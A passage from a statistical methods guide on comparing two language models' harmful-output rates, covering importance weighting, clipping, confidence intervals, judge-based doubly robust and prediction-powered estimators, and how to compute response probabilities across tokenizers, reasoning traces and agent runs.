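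In the malware example, the baseline's harmful responses would also pass the check. The developer can find out what the baseline's sample is missing only by examining the candidate's harmful responses. Beh and colleagues' condition for IPS to converge suggests a test. The developer labels some candidate responses and calculates how much each harmful one would add to the IPS estimate if it appeared once among the baseline's responses. With 28,000 baseline responses and a candidate rate of 1%, a response with a weight of 280 would add 1 percentage point, which is the entire true rate. If several of the candidate's harmful responses have weights above 30 or so, the IPS estimate is not reliable.

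Missing support doesn't bias the pooled weighted estimator, so the main concern is wrong probabilities. Each score s is an average of +1 for the candidate and −1 for the baseline, weighted by the probability that each model wrote the text. The scores of the harmful responses should therefore sum to roughly the number from the candidate minus the number from the baseline. The gap between that sum and the actual difference has a standard error of about the square root of the sum of 1 − s². In the earlier test, with 22 harmful responses from the candidate and 44 from the baseline, the scores should sum to about −22. If they summed to −5 and their squares to 11, the gap would be 17, with a standard error of √(66 − 11), or 7.4. That is a gap of 2.3 standard errors, which is good reason to distrust the probabilities.

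### Clipping and shrinking the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Harm labels are never negative, so lowering a weight can only lower an IPS estimate. Clipping therefore makes the candidate look safer than it is, by an amount that depends on how many harmful responses have weights above the cap.

In the earlier example where the candidate's true rate was 6%, half of that rate came from a response with a weight of 3,000. Capping weights at 50 lowers the expected estimate to 3.05% and, with 5,000 baseline responses, reduces the standard error from 13 percentage points to 0.3. The typical error is much smaller, but the estimate is almost always about three points too low, and collecting more data will not correct this.

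Clipping biases the estimate of the candidate's rate downward, so if the clipped estimate is still clearly above the baseline's rate, the developer can conclude that the candidate is more harmful, but an estimate below the baseline's rate does not show that the candidate is safer. With self-normalised weights, a high estimate no longer supports that conclusion, because clipping the weights of harmless responses reduces the denominator and can raise the estimate.

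Clipping a small share of weights can still have a large effect on a harm estimate, although papers sometimes report a small share as evidence that clipping did little. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) capped its weights at 50 and reports that this affected at most 0.29% of them. In a harm comparison, 0.29% of responses could include more than half of the harmful ones if the harmful-output rate were 0.5%. The share is even less informative when the cap applies to each step of a sequence. Lee et al. capped each treatment step's ratio at 20. For a policy that chose treatments at random, the cap affected under 1% of steps, yet a single patient had 99% of the total weight.

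Shrinking moves all the weights towards 1. If the developer replaces w with 1 + λ(w − 1), for some λ between 0 and 1, the expected estimate is λ × p_A + (1 − λ) × p_B. Setting λ to 0.5 halves the estimated difference between the models. This bias makes both improvements and regressions look smaller. Dividing the estimated difference by λ corrects the bias but brings back all the variance.

Vehtari and colleagues instead use Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution. This causes less bias than clipping them all to one value. Smoothing can't make up for a kind of response missing from the sample, and a handful of harmful responses is too few for a good fit.

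The pooled weighted estimator needs none of these repairs when the probabilities are exact, because its scores are already bounded and unbiased.

### Weighting part of the response

A long response often becomes harmful well before it ends. If the text up to some token makes the response harmful regardless of what follows, the developer can compute the weight from those tokens alone. The estimate remains unbiased because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1 under each model.

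Suppose responses are 500 tokens long and become harmful by token 60. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence on harmful responses falls from 5 nats to 0.6. In the normal case from the previous section, the pooled weighted estimator needs 24% of the ordinary sample instead of 83%.

The labeller has to mark the first point at which the text so far would count as harmful on its own. If the labeller uses hindsight, the stopping point depends on later tokens and the argument no longer holds. The method also fails if later text can make a response harmless again, for example under a policy that excuses dangerous text if the model then retracts it. For many kinds of harm, such as working instructions for a weapon, a later retraction would hardly matter. If the useful detail comes only at the end, the method is still valid but saves little.

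### Weighting by a coarser description

As *OTROPE* notes, small differences between two models' token probabilities can add up to weak overlap between their distributions over whole responses. The developer can avoid this by comparing how often the models give each type of response, instead of the probability of the exact wording. The types could be refusal and compliance, topics, or clusters of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A response's weight is then the candidate's frequency of that type divided by the baseline's. The developer can estimate both frequencies from unlabelled responses.

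*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* similarly describes each of the coach's turns by its choice of tool and style, and uses classifiers to estimate how likely each choice was. It doesn't claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations.

Coarse weights restore overlap but rely on the assumption that responses of the same type to the same prompt are equally likely to be harmful whichever model wrote them. Suppose the baseline complies with 5% of requests and 20% of its compliant answers are harmful, so its harmful-output rate is 1%. The candidate complies with 10%, so each compliant answer has a weight of 2 and the candidate's estimated rate is 2%, double the baseline's. But if the candidate has learned to leave out dangerous details and only 5% of its compliant answers are harmful, its true rate is 0.5%, half the baseline's.

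The pooled weighted estimator also loses its guarantee when the weights are coarse, such as when they depend only on whether a model refuses or complies. If both models comply equally often, every compliant answer scores zero and the estimated difference is zero, even if the candidate's compliant answers are twice as likely to be harmful. Safety training often changes what a model says when it complies, so these weights seem too coarse for most model upgrades. Dividing answers into finer types makes it more plausible that answers of the same type are equally likely to be harmful from either model, but it reduces the overlap between the models again.

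### Going through an intermediate model

When the models are far apart, the developer can also compare them in two smaller steps, using an intermediate model. Sanz-Alonso mentions this gradual approach, called tempering, as an alternative to a larger sample. If the log ratios are normally distributed and the intermediate model is exactly halfway, each step has a quarter of the original divergence, so a divergence of 10 nats becomes two steps of 2.5 nats. For a candidate rate of 0.1%, the minimum sample for IPS from the previous section falls from 22 million responses to about 12,000.

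Those 12,000 responses have to come from the intermediate model, and someone has to label them. Using an intermediate model makes sense if the labels already exist, for instance because it was an earlier release. Otherwise, it is usually better for the developer to label the candidate's own responses.

The middle algorithm of Konishi and colleagues exists only as a formula, so it needs no labels of its own. In their simulations, the resulting pooled weighted estimator made fewer selection errors than either IPS or the ordinary difference at every level of similarity. The estimator cannot create overlap between two models that have none, because the middle algorithm rarely gives a response unless both models are reasonably likely to give it.

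A real intermediate model doesn't help the pooled weighted estimator much either. In the 10-nat example, suppose the developer labels equal numbers of responses from all three models and adds the two pooled comparisons. If all three have the same rate, the variance is about 2% lower than the paired difference's, but this requires 50% more labels. Pooling the two original models directly lowers the variance by 4%.

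### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which requires many harmful responses, none with a dominant weight.

Even without weights, the assumption fails when there are few harmful responses. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 500 responses has an 8% chance of containing no harmful ones. The estimate, its standard error and the width of the interval are then all zero. For unweighted rates, exact binomial intervals solve this problem.

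The interval is usually too narrow when weights are large, as in the earlier example with a weight of 3,000. Bootstrapping (recomputing the estimate on many resamples of the data) does not solve this, because a resample cannot contain a response that the original sample lacks. It is still useful when there are many harmful responses and several come from the same prompt, provided the developer resamples whole prompts, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* does.

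An interval can also be reliable but useless for comparing models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, intervals from self-normalised weights contained the true value 98% of the time, but the estimates ranked only 38% of pairs correctly.

Bounded scores make it possible to compute intervals that do not assume normality. In the pooled weighted estimator, one harmful response can change the estimate by at most 1/n. The price of such a guarantee depends on how much the developer knows about the variance. Take 4,700 prompts and a variance of 0.003 per pair of responses, a fifth of the paired difference's in the worked example:

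| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.16 points |
| Bernstein's inequality, with the variance known | 0.28 points |
| Bernstein's inequality, with the variance estimated from the data | 1.1 points |
| Hoeffding's inequality, using only the bounds | 7.9 points |

Only the first two are narrow enough to separate rates of 1% and 0.5%. The developer will probably use the normal interval and should then report the number of harmful responses and their scores alongside it. The normal interval should be a reasonable approximation with at least a few dozen harmful responses, but not with a number near the theoretical limit of about eight.

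If neither model gives a harmful response to any of n prompts, every method estimates a difference of zero. The developer can still claim with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of similar prompts would draw a harmful response from either model. The two rates therefore differ by at most about 3/n, or one percentage point for 300 prompts, but this does not show which model is safer.

A sample of n responses drawn only from the baseline, none of them harmful, supports a much weaker claim. It gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the baseline's rate, but it bounds the candidate's rate only if the developer can also establish a maximum for the weights of harmful responses. If no harmful response is more than 20 times as likely under the candidate as under the baseline, 3,000 harmless baseline responses give upper bounds of 0.1% for the baseline and 2% for the candidate. The data cannot confirm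 that maximum, because it has to hold for responses that nobody has seen.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

These options give a developer many chances to find a favourable answer. Suppose two models are equally harmful and the pooled estimator needs a fifth of the ordinary sample. The pooled estimate and the paired difference then have a correlation of about 0.45, and reporting whichever is significant at the 5% level gives a false positive about 9% of the time. Trying several caps or descriptions would raise that rate.

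Before seeing any labels, the developer should write down the prompts, the definition of harm, the number of responses, the main estimator and the method for computing the interval. The plan should also include any cap, stopping rule for partial responses or set of response types. Lee et al., for example, fixed their cap in advance. If the choice of estimator depends on how much the models overlap, the developer can use a small pilot sample to choose, provided the pilot's labels are excluded from the final result. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also recommends specifying comparisons in advance and correcting for multiple tests when there are many candidates, because the best-looking result is usually partly due to luck.

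When the probabilities are exact and harm is rare, the pooled weighted estimator is a sensible main analysis, even if the overlap may turn out to be poor. The plan should include a fallback in case the probabilities fail their checks, and the natural choice is the paired difference. A convenient check is to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in harmful counts. When the probabilities are right, the gap between these two is uncorrelated with the pooled estimate, so looking at the gap before reporting the pooled estimate barely changes the chance of a false positive. The same is not true of falling back to the paired difference, so the developer should report both estimates whenever the check fails.

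## Adding a cheap judge: doubly robust estimators

An automated judge, usually a language model with instructions for recognising harm, can label responses far more cheaply than an expert, but it makes more mistakes. It favours long responses and, as Frauen and colleagues note, may also favour its own writing. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment. A developer may therefore have judge labels for every response but trusted labels, from experts or a stronger judge, for only a few. Doubly robust estimators use the judge's labels to estimate the difference in harmful-output rates, then correct that estimate using the trusted labels, weighted by the response probabilities.

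### A first estimate and a correction

Let g(x,y) be the judge's label, which is 1 if the judge flags the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The developer has n randomly chosen responses from each model with trusted labels, and N more from each model with judge labels only. The estimate is the sum of two parts:

first estimate = (1/N) × (the candidate's flagged responses − the baseline's flagged responses)

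correction = (1/n) × the sum of s × (h − g) over all responses with trusted labels

Here h is the trusted label, g is the judge's label, and s is the score from the pooled weighted estimator, (A − B) / (A + B). The error h − g is +1 when the judge misses a harmful response, −1 when it flags a harmless one, and 0 when it is right. The developer therefore needs response probabilities only where the judge is wrong.

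The estimate is unbiased, however bad the judge is, as long as the probabilities are right and the developer did not use these trusted labels to build the judge. If the candidate gives a response with probability A and the baseline gives it with probability B, the response adds (A − B) × g to the first estimate on average, where g is the judge's label. The response appears on average A + B times per pair of labelled responses, so it adds (A + B) × s × (h − g) to the correction, where h is the trusted label. Since s is (A − B) / (A + B), this equals (A − B) × (h − g). The judge's label cancels when the two amounts are added, leaving (A − B) × h, which is the response's contribution to the true difference.

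For the prompt with three possible responses, suppose the judge flags only the first harmful response. Both models give that response equally often, so the estimate from the judge's labels alone averages zero. The judge misses the second harmful response, which appears 0.03 times per pair with a score of −1/3, so the correction averages −0.01. Adding the two averages gives the true difference of −1 percentage point.

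Jeunen calls this estimator Δ-DR and computes the first part exactly, by adding up the predictions for every possible action. With language models, the developer has to average over a large sample instead.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is also unbiased when the probabilities are wrong, provided the judge's errors average zero for every response. Errors that average zero add no bias however they are weighted. A cheap harm judge won't meet this condition, but a developer with exact probabilities doesn't need it because those probabilities already make the estimate unbiased.

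Doubly robust estimators are useful in practice because a decent judge reduces the bias caused by small errors in the probabilities. The bias is the error in the score multiplied by the judge's error, averaged over responses. Suppose the true rates are 0.5% for the candidate and 1% for the baseline, and every score is 10% too small. The pooled weighted estimator then gives a difference of −0.45 percentage points instead of −0.50. If a judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 0.5% of harmless ones, its first estimate is about −0.40 points. Only the remaining −0.10 depends on the scores, so the doubly robust estimate is −0.49.

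This protection is much weaker when all the trusted labels come from the baseline, because the correction must then multiply each error by the importance weight w. *OTROPE* proves that if overlap is poor and nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction almost disappears and the estimate is nearly the same as the judge's own. In the rare samples that contain a huge weight, the correction is far too large. With labels from both models, poor overlap moves the scores towards +1 and −1, so the correction keeps its full size.

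### Why the two savings multiply

If N is large, nearly all the variance comes from the correction. When the judge's errors are rare, the variance per pair of labelled responses is about

the sum over responses of [(A − B)² / (A + B)] × (h − g)²

averaged over prompts. Jeunen derives the same product of disagreement between the models and squared prediction error. A response adds noise only if the judge is wrong about it and the models give it with different probabilities.

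The pooled weighted estimator has h² in place of (h − g)². If the weights alone cut the required sample to a fifth and the judge halves the squared error, using both cuts it to a tenth. This assumes that the models overlap as much on the responses the judge gets wrong as they do on harmful responses in general.

Which responses a judge mislabels can matter more than how many it mislabels. In the three-response example, a judge that flags only the second harmful response misses more than half of all harm, yet the correction is always zero because both models give the missed response equally often.

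A judge can also reduce noise that weighting does not. If the N unlabelled responses answer new prompts, the first estimate averages over many more prompts than the trusted labels cover, which helps most when harm is concentrated on a few prompts.

### A judge of rare harm

Suppose a model's harmful-output rate is 1%, and the judge misses 20% of harmful responses and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 1,000 are harmful. The judge flags 800 of these and misses 200. It also flags 495 of the 99,000 harmless responses.

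Without a judge, the average of h² is 0.0100. With the judge's raw labels, 695 responses have an error of +1 or −1, so the average of (h − g)² is about 0.0070. A judge that seems quite accurate therefore reduces the variance by only 30%.

Calibrating the judge reduces the average squared error to about 0.0051. Of the 1,295 responses it flags, 800 are harmful, a precision of 62%. If the developer sets g to 0.62 instead of 1 for flagged responses, the squared error is 0.15 for each correct flag and 0.38 for each false flag, but it is still 1 for each harmful response the judge misses.

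| Judge | Average squared error, raw | Average squared error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Misses 20% of harm, flags 0.5% of harmless responses | 0.0070 | 0.0051 |
| Misses 2%, flags 0.5% | 0.0052 | 0.0035 |
| Misses 20%, flags 0.05% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Misses 20%, flags 2% | 0.0218 | 0.0077 |

These figures agree with the variance formulas for yes-or-no judges that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

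Most of the judge's errors are false flags because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. A false-flag rate of 0.5% produces more than twice as many errors as missing a fifth of the harmful responses. Cutting false flags tenfold lowers the raw figure from 0.0070 to 0.0025, while cutting misses tenfold lowers it to 0.0052.

Raw labels reduce the variance only if more than half of the flags are right. Below that, as in the last row, they do more damage than ignoring the judge. Calibrated labels always help, and when harm is rare they save a simple fraction of the trusted labels:

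saving = share of harmful responses the judge flags × share of flags that are right

For the judge in the example, the saving is 0.80 × 0.62, or 49%. If the same judge assessed a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, only 14% of its flags would be right. The saving would fall to 11%, and using the judge's raw labels would make the variance about five times as large as it would be without the judge.

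A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to this saving. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot responses. Such a figure is informative when the two answers are about equally common, but with a harm rate of 1%, a judge that never flags anything agrees with 99% of the labels and provides no saving.

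### Prediction-powered inference

If the developer has trusted labels from both models, the correction also works without response probabilities. Each error from the candidate counts +1 and each from the baseline −1, as in the paired difference. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. The PPI++ variant multiplies the judge's labels by a constant chosen to minimise the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, the best constant gives the same precision as calibrating the judge.

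In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply PPI to the difference between two systems on shared inputs. They show that with plenty of unlabelled data, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in the judge's scores. For rare, scattered harm, this share nearly equals the product above.

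If the baseline's harmful-output rate is again 1% and the candidate's is 0.5%, with the same judge, 55% of the judge's flags across both models are correct. Using the calibrated judge therefore reduces the number of trusted labels needed by 44%. PPI needs about 2,600 labelled responses from each model, compared with 4,700 without the judge. With the judge's raw labels, PPI needs about 4,000.

Weighting reduces these numbers further if both models are reasonably likely to give the responses that the judge gets wrong. If all the relevant log ratios are 1 nat in size, the pooled weighted estimator needs about 1,000 responses from each model without a judge and roughly 560 with one. If the log ratios are 5 nats, weighting saves just 3% of the labels that PPI needs, so the developer can leave out the weights.

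With 20,000 unlabelled responses from each model, the first estimate contributes about a tenth of the variance that 80% power allows, so PPI needs about 2,900 labelled responses per model instead of 2,600. Generating those 40,000 unlabelled responses costs about $900 at the prices in the first section, before any judging. When the models overlap well, the developer can use fewer unlabelled responses by also applying the score s to the first estimate. This requires probabilities only for the flagged responses.

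Gao and colleagues tested PPI on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation evaluation. They drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 without, and repeated this 1,000 times per setting. With one language-model judge, 95% intervals based on the judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. PPI's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. Testing the two systems on separate inputs instead of shared ones raised the variance of PPI's estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

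Their simulations also showed that the usual normal-approximation test can give too many false positives when there are few labels. They suggest a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences. A harm comparison with thousands of labels can have the same problem, because only a few dozen of the errors may be nonzero.

### Fitting the judge where the models disagree

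Calibrating to precision minimises the average squared error, but the variance depends on the squared error multiplied by the disagreement between the models. The best value for a flagged response can therefore be quite different from the precision.

Suppose that, in the comparison of 1% with 0.5%, the log ratios on harmful responses are 1 nat in size. Suppose also that the judge's false flags all fall on harmless responses that only one of the models ever gives, perhaps because the candidate phrases its warnings in a new way. Each false flag then has a squared score of 1, and each harmful response has a squared score of 0.21. Setting g to 0.55, the judge's precision across both models, increases the number of labelled responses needed per model from 1,000 without a judge to about 1,300.

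The remedy is to weight each response by s² when fitting the judge. For a yes-or-no judge, the value for a flagged response becomes the sum of s² over correct flags divided by the sum of s² over all flags. Here this value is 0.21, and the requirement falls to about 830.

Jeunen's Δ-MRDR, short for "more robust doubly robust", applies the same idea to any model that predicts outcomes. The training loss multiplies each squared prediction error by the squared weight, so errors count more in cases where the two systems behave differently. In a simulated recommender, most users were erratic and a small group was more predictable. Only one of the two systems targeted the small group. Over 10,000 trials, Δ-MRDR had 75% less variance than the weighted estimator with the best constant subtracted, and 8% less than ordinary doubly robust estimation.

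Most of the 75% reduction therefore came from having a predictor at all, since ordinary doubly robust estimation already achieved about 73%. Jeunen also designed the simulation to make an ordinary fit perform poorly, using a simple model that could not fit both groups well, so 8% may be too high. A developer with a fixed judge can get much of the benefit by choosing one or two calibration values this way.

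### A judge that errs differently on the two models

A developer might calibrate the judge on the baseline's labels and apply it to each new candidate without collecting more labels. This can fail even if the judge has identical error rates on both models, because its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common harm is. With the judge above, 62% of the flags on the baseline's outputs are correct, but only 45% of those on the candidate's are. Calibrating on the baseline therefore gives an estimate of 0.76% for the candidate's harmful-output rate instead of the true 0.5%, which misses about half of the improvement.

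*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for the judge's error rates instead of its precision, which avoids this problem if those rates are the same on both models. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this kind of correction has higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect.

Neither calibration works if the judge's error rates change between the two models. Suppose the judge flags 1% of the candidate's harmless responses instead of 0.5%, because those responses are longer and more detailed. The calibration based on the baseline's precision then gives the candidate a rate of 1.06%, so a model that is half as harmful as its predecessor looks slightly worse. PPI fails in the same way if all the trusted labels come from the baseline. *OTROPE* proves that PPI's bias is then the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models.

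Judges do vary this much. Chen, Lu and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 predicted human choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They added the share of wins it identified correctly to the share of losses it identified correctly, so guessing scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 2. GPT-5.2 scored 1.46 on comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.14 on comparisons with Qwen3-235B, although each figure comes from fewer than 50 human labels.

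*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends auditing the calibrated judge on each new model. The developer labels a small sample of the model's outputs and tests whether the judge's errors average zero. In the paper's test of five configurations, the baseline's calibration failed only for the deliberately unhelpful one, where the scores were off by the equivalent of 31 points out of 100.

A shift that large is easy to detect, but smaller shifts matter when harm is rare, and those are hard to detect. In the example with 1% false flags, an audit would need about 1,300 trusted labels on the candidate's outputs to detect the shift with 80% power. With about 1,600 labels and no judge, the developer could show that the candidate is safer than a baseline whose harm rate is known. It makes more sense to use the candidate's labels in the correction, which removes the bias whether or not a test would have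 detected it.

With labels from both models, PPI remains unbiased even if the judge treats the two models differently. The weighted correction also requires the judge to give the same text the same label, on average, whichever model wrote it. Otherwise the judge's label does not cancel in the proof. The developer should therefore hide the model's name from the judge and use one calibration for both models, even though the judge's precision differs between them.

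### Keeping the fit separate from the correction

The correction measures the judge's errors, so it works only on labels that weren't used to fit the judge. If a flexible judge memorised the trusted labels, its errors on those responses would all be zero. The correction would also be zero, and the estimate would keep all of the judge's mistakes on new responses.

Labels from earlier evaluations are the safest training data. Without them, the developer can divide the prompts into, say, five groups, calibrate the judge on four and compute its errors on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each group has been held out once. All responses to a prompt should stay in the same group. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which corrects a judge using ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, likewise assumes that both the predictor and the weights are independent of the data used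 in the correction.

The number of flagged or harmful responses limits how much the developer can fit. A sample of 2,600 pairs contains about 57 flagged responses and 39 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the precision with a standard error of about 7 percentage points but far too few to train a new harm classifier. A 7-point error in the precision raises the variance by only about 1%.

The confidence interval also has to account for the fitting. Gao and colleagues caution that using the same labels to choose the PPI++ constant and to estimate the variance can make intervals too narrow. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, 95% intervals that ignored the judge's errors never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained it 70% to 89% of the time. Adding the correction and refitting the calibration in every bootstrap resample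 raised coverage to about 95%.

### Savings in tests on language models

Frauen and colleagues describe the size of the practical gains from correcting judges as an open question, and published results vary widely. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports the largest saving, with 99% accuracy in ranking pairs of configurations at a fourteenth of the cost of full labelling. It used trusted labels for 5% of the data, each costing 16 times as much as a label from the cheap judge, and shared one calibration across five configurations. The trusted labels were quality scores, so the result does not apply to harm labels, which are almost always zero.

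Chen, Lu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They used about 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models, plus judge labels for the other 90% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI. But an ordinary interval from the same human labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges were apparently too weak to reduce the number of human labels needed.

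The gain can also be small if the developer has already used the judge to choose which responses humans label. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided responses into ten groups by judge score and sampled from each group for human labeling in proportion to its size. Correcting the estimate with the scores then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests, so the gains from judge-based sampling and correction do not simply multiply.

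*OTROPE* combined judge scores with reweighted human labels of older models' responses to estimate a newer model's win rate. Response probabilities were unavailable, so it matched responses by embedding similarity. On RewardBench 2, with 1,600 labelled responses, the average error in the win rate was 0.256 with a panel of small judges alone, 0.258 with reweighted human labels alone, and 0.071 with both. The correction assumes that judges make similar errors on similar texts, which is doubtful for harm, where one added detail can change the label.

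*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports the only one of these tests that used probabilities computed by the language models themselves, and it found no benefit from the weights. Doubly robust estimation ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the calibrated judge alone. The weighted part reused the baseline's responses and had the poor overlap and unreliable probabilities described in the previous section. The bounded score s would address the poor overlap but not the wrong probabilities.

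## Obtaining response probabilities from language models

The pooled weighted estimator can handle poor overlap, but its scores are correct only if the developer knows how probable each harmful response was under both models. These probabilities must be for the models as they ran in the test, with the same prompts, sampling settings and software.

### Scoring a response

To find the probability of a finished response under the other model, the developer takes four steps:

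1. Build the input that the other model would have received for the same prompt, including its system prompt and chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation).
2. Append the tokens of the response, including the token that ends it.
3. Run the model once over the whole text. At every position, this gives a probability for each possible next token.
4. Look up the log probability of each token in the response and add them up. The prompt's tokens do not count.

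Suppose a response has three tokens. The candidate gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The whole response has probability 0.36 under the candidate and 0.192 under the baseline, so the log ratio is 0.63 nats and the score is 0.30. For the model that wrote the response, the developer can repeat the four steps or use the log probabilities recorded during generation.

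In the worked example from the first section, about 70 of the 9,400 responses are harmful. Scoring those under both models takes 140 passes and costs less than a dollar. Generating all the responses costs about $200, and labelling them takes 470 hours.

Scoring can be slower than generating if the software is not built for scoring. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) timed both on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. A fast inference engine generated 512 short responses in about 7 seconds, while a scoring pass in the training code took 54 seconds, including 19 seconds of redundant work. The difference hardly matters when there are only a few dozen harmful responses to score.

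### Sampling settings and system prompts

Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours probable tokens. At temperature T, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one of them has probability 0.1 under the candidate and 0.2 under the baseline. At temperature 1, the candidate is half as likely as the baseline to pick that token. At temperature 0.5, the two probabilities fall to 0.012 and 0.059, so the candidate is about a fifth as likely to pick it. Lower temperatures therefore tend to reduce overlap. At temperature 0, each model has only one possible response to a prompt.

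Many systems also cut off improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Every other token gets probability zero, so a response containing even one such token is impossible. If each token of a baseline response has a 0.5% chance of falling outside the set the candidate keeps, only 8% of 500-token responses remain possible under the candidate. The pooled weighted estimator stays unbiased but saves little, whereas IPS misses any harmful response that the baseline's cutoff rules out.

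The developer needs the probabilities after these adjustments, but some software reports the probabilities before them. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.98 on average, the unadjusted log probabilities are too low by about 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats over 500 tokens. Part of this error cancels in the ratio if the cutoff removes similar amounts of probability from both models. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) avoids the problem by sampling at temperature 1 without top-p. A developer can do the same, but this estimates the harmful-output rate at those settings, which may differ from the rate in the product.

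If the two models run with different system prompts, the developer scores every response twice, once with the candidate and its system prompt and once with the baseline and its own. Using the same system prompt for both would give the wrong probabilities for at least one model, because that model runs with a different prompt.

### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the same text usually has many possible splits. A model might write "unsafe" as one token or as "un" followed by "safe". If both models use the same tokenizer, the developer can treat the exact token sequence as the response and ignore other splits. This requires saving the tokens, because converting them to text and back can produce a different sequence. Li and colleagues list this conversion as a cause of wrong probabilities.

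If the tokenizers differ, the developer has to compare the probabilities of the text itself, summing over all the ways to split it into tokens. For example, if a model writes a word as one token with probability 0.020 and as two tokens with probability 0.001, the word's probability is 0.021. A long response has far too many splits to add up. Scoring only the standard split gives a lower bound on the text's probability, and the shortfall can accumulate over hundreds of words. Weighting is therefore much easier between two versions of a model that share a tokenizer.

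### Hidden reasoning and output filters

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer, and the answer depends on it. Angell and colleagues show that the correct weight in this case is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the reasoning and the answer together, even if the judge reads only the answer. The reasoning tokens therefore add to the log ratio too. At 0.01 nats per token, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add about 20 nats, which removes almost all of the saving.

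The developer could instead use the probability of the answer alone, averaged over all the reasoning that might have led to it. The overlap would be at least as good, because two models may reach the same answer by different reasoning. But the average is hard to compute. The developer would have to sample many chains of thought from each model and score the answer after each one, and most chains would make that exact wording very improbable. A ratio of two such estimates is also biased, even if each estimate is unbiased.

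Output filters, which block some responses after the model has written them, are easier to handle. If both models have the same filter, the developer keeps the probabilities from before the filter and labels every blocked response 0. If the filters differ, each harmful response contributes

[A × (1 if it passes the candidate's filter, otherwise 0) − B × (1 if it passes the baseline's filter, otherwise 0)] / (A + B)

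where A and B are its probabilities under the candidate and the baseline. A harmful response that both models are equally likely to write, and that only the candidate's filter blocks, therefore contributes −0.5 instead of zero. The developer needs the text from before the filter to calculate this.

Some systems regenerate a response until one passes a check. The probability of each passing response is then its original probability divided by the pass rate for that prompt, so the developer has to estimate that rate too. Discarding responses that time out or run too long has the same effect.

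### Conversations and agent runs

In a conversation, the text also includes messages from the user, and in an agent run it includes results from tools such as a search engine. The candidate's probability of a whole run is

(the product of its probabilities for its own turns) × (the product of the probabilities of the users' and tools' turns)

where each probability depends on everything that came before. If users and tools respond to the same history in the same way whichever model is running, their product is the same for the baseline and cancels:

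w = the product over the model's turns of A(turn | history) / B(turn | history)

The developer therefore never needs to know how probable a user's message or a search result was. Angell and colleagues propose the same formula for multi-turn tests in which a simulated user produces the messages.

The cancellation fails if the environments differ. A simulated user might be told which model it is talking to, or a website might change between the two tests. The developer can prevent this by using the same simulator and saved copies of websites.

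The models' own log ratios do not cancel. An agent that writes 300 tokens in each of 20 turns produces 6,000 tokens, so even a divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 6 nats and removes most of the saving. If the harm is complete by the third turn, the developer can sum the log ratios over the first three turns only.

### Who can get the probabilities

Jeunen's propensity weights require the probability of every response under both models. Developers with access to both models' parameters can compute these probabilities, as can anyone comparing two open-weight models. People who can reach a model only through an API (an interface for sending it requests) often cannot, because the API would have to return probabilities for text that another model wrote. Many APIs return them only for the model's own output, or not at all.

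Posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe limits on access to log probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that log probabilities are not supported with reasoning models. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log probabilities for the tokens they generate if the user turns reasoning off, but not if the user also requires a fixed output format. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and believes that OpenAI alters the values it returns to conceal special tokens. If so, those values would be unsuitable for weighting.

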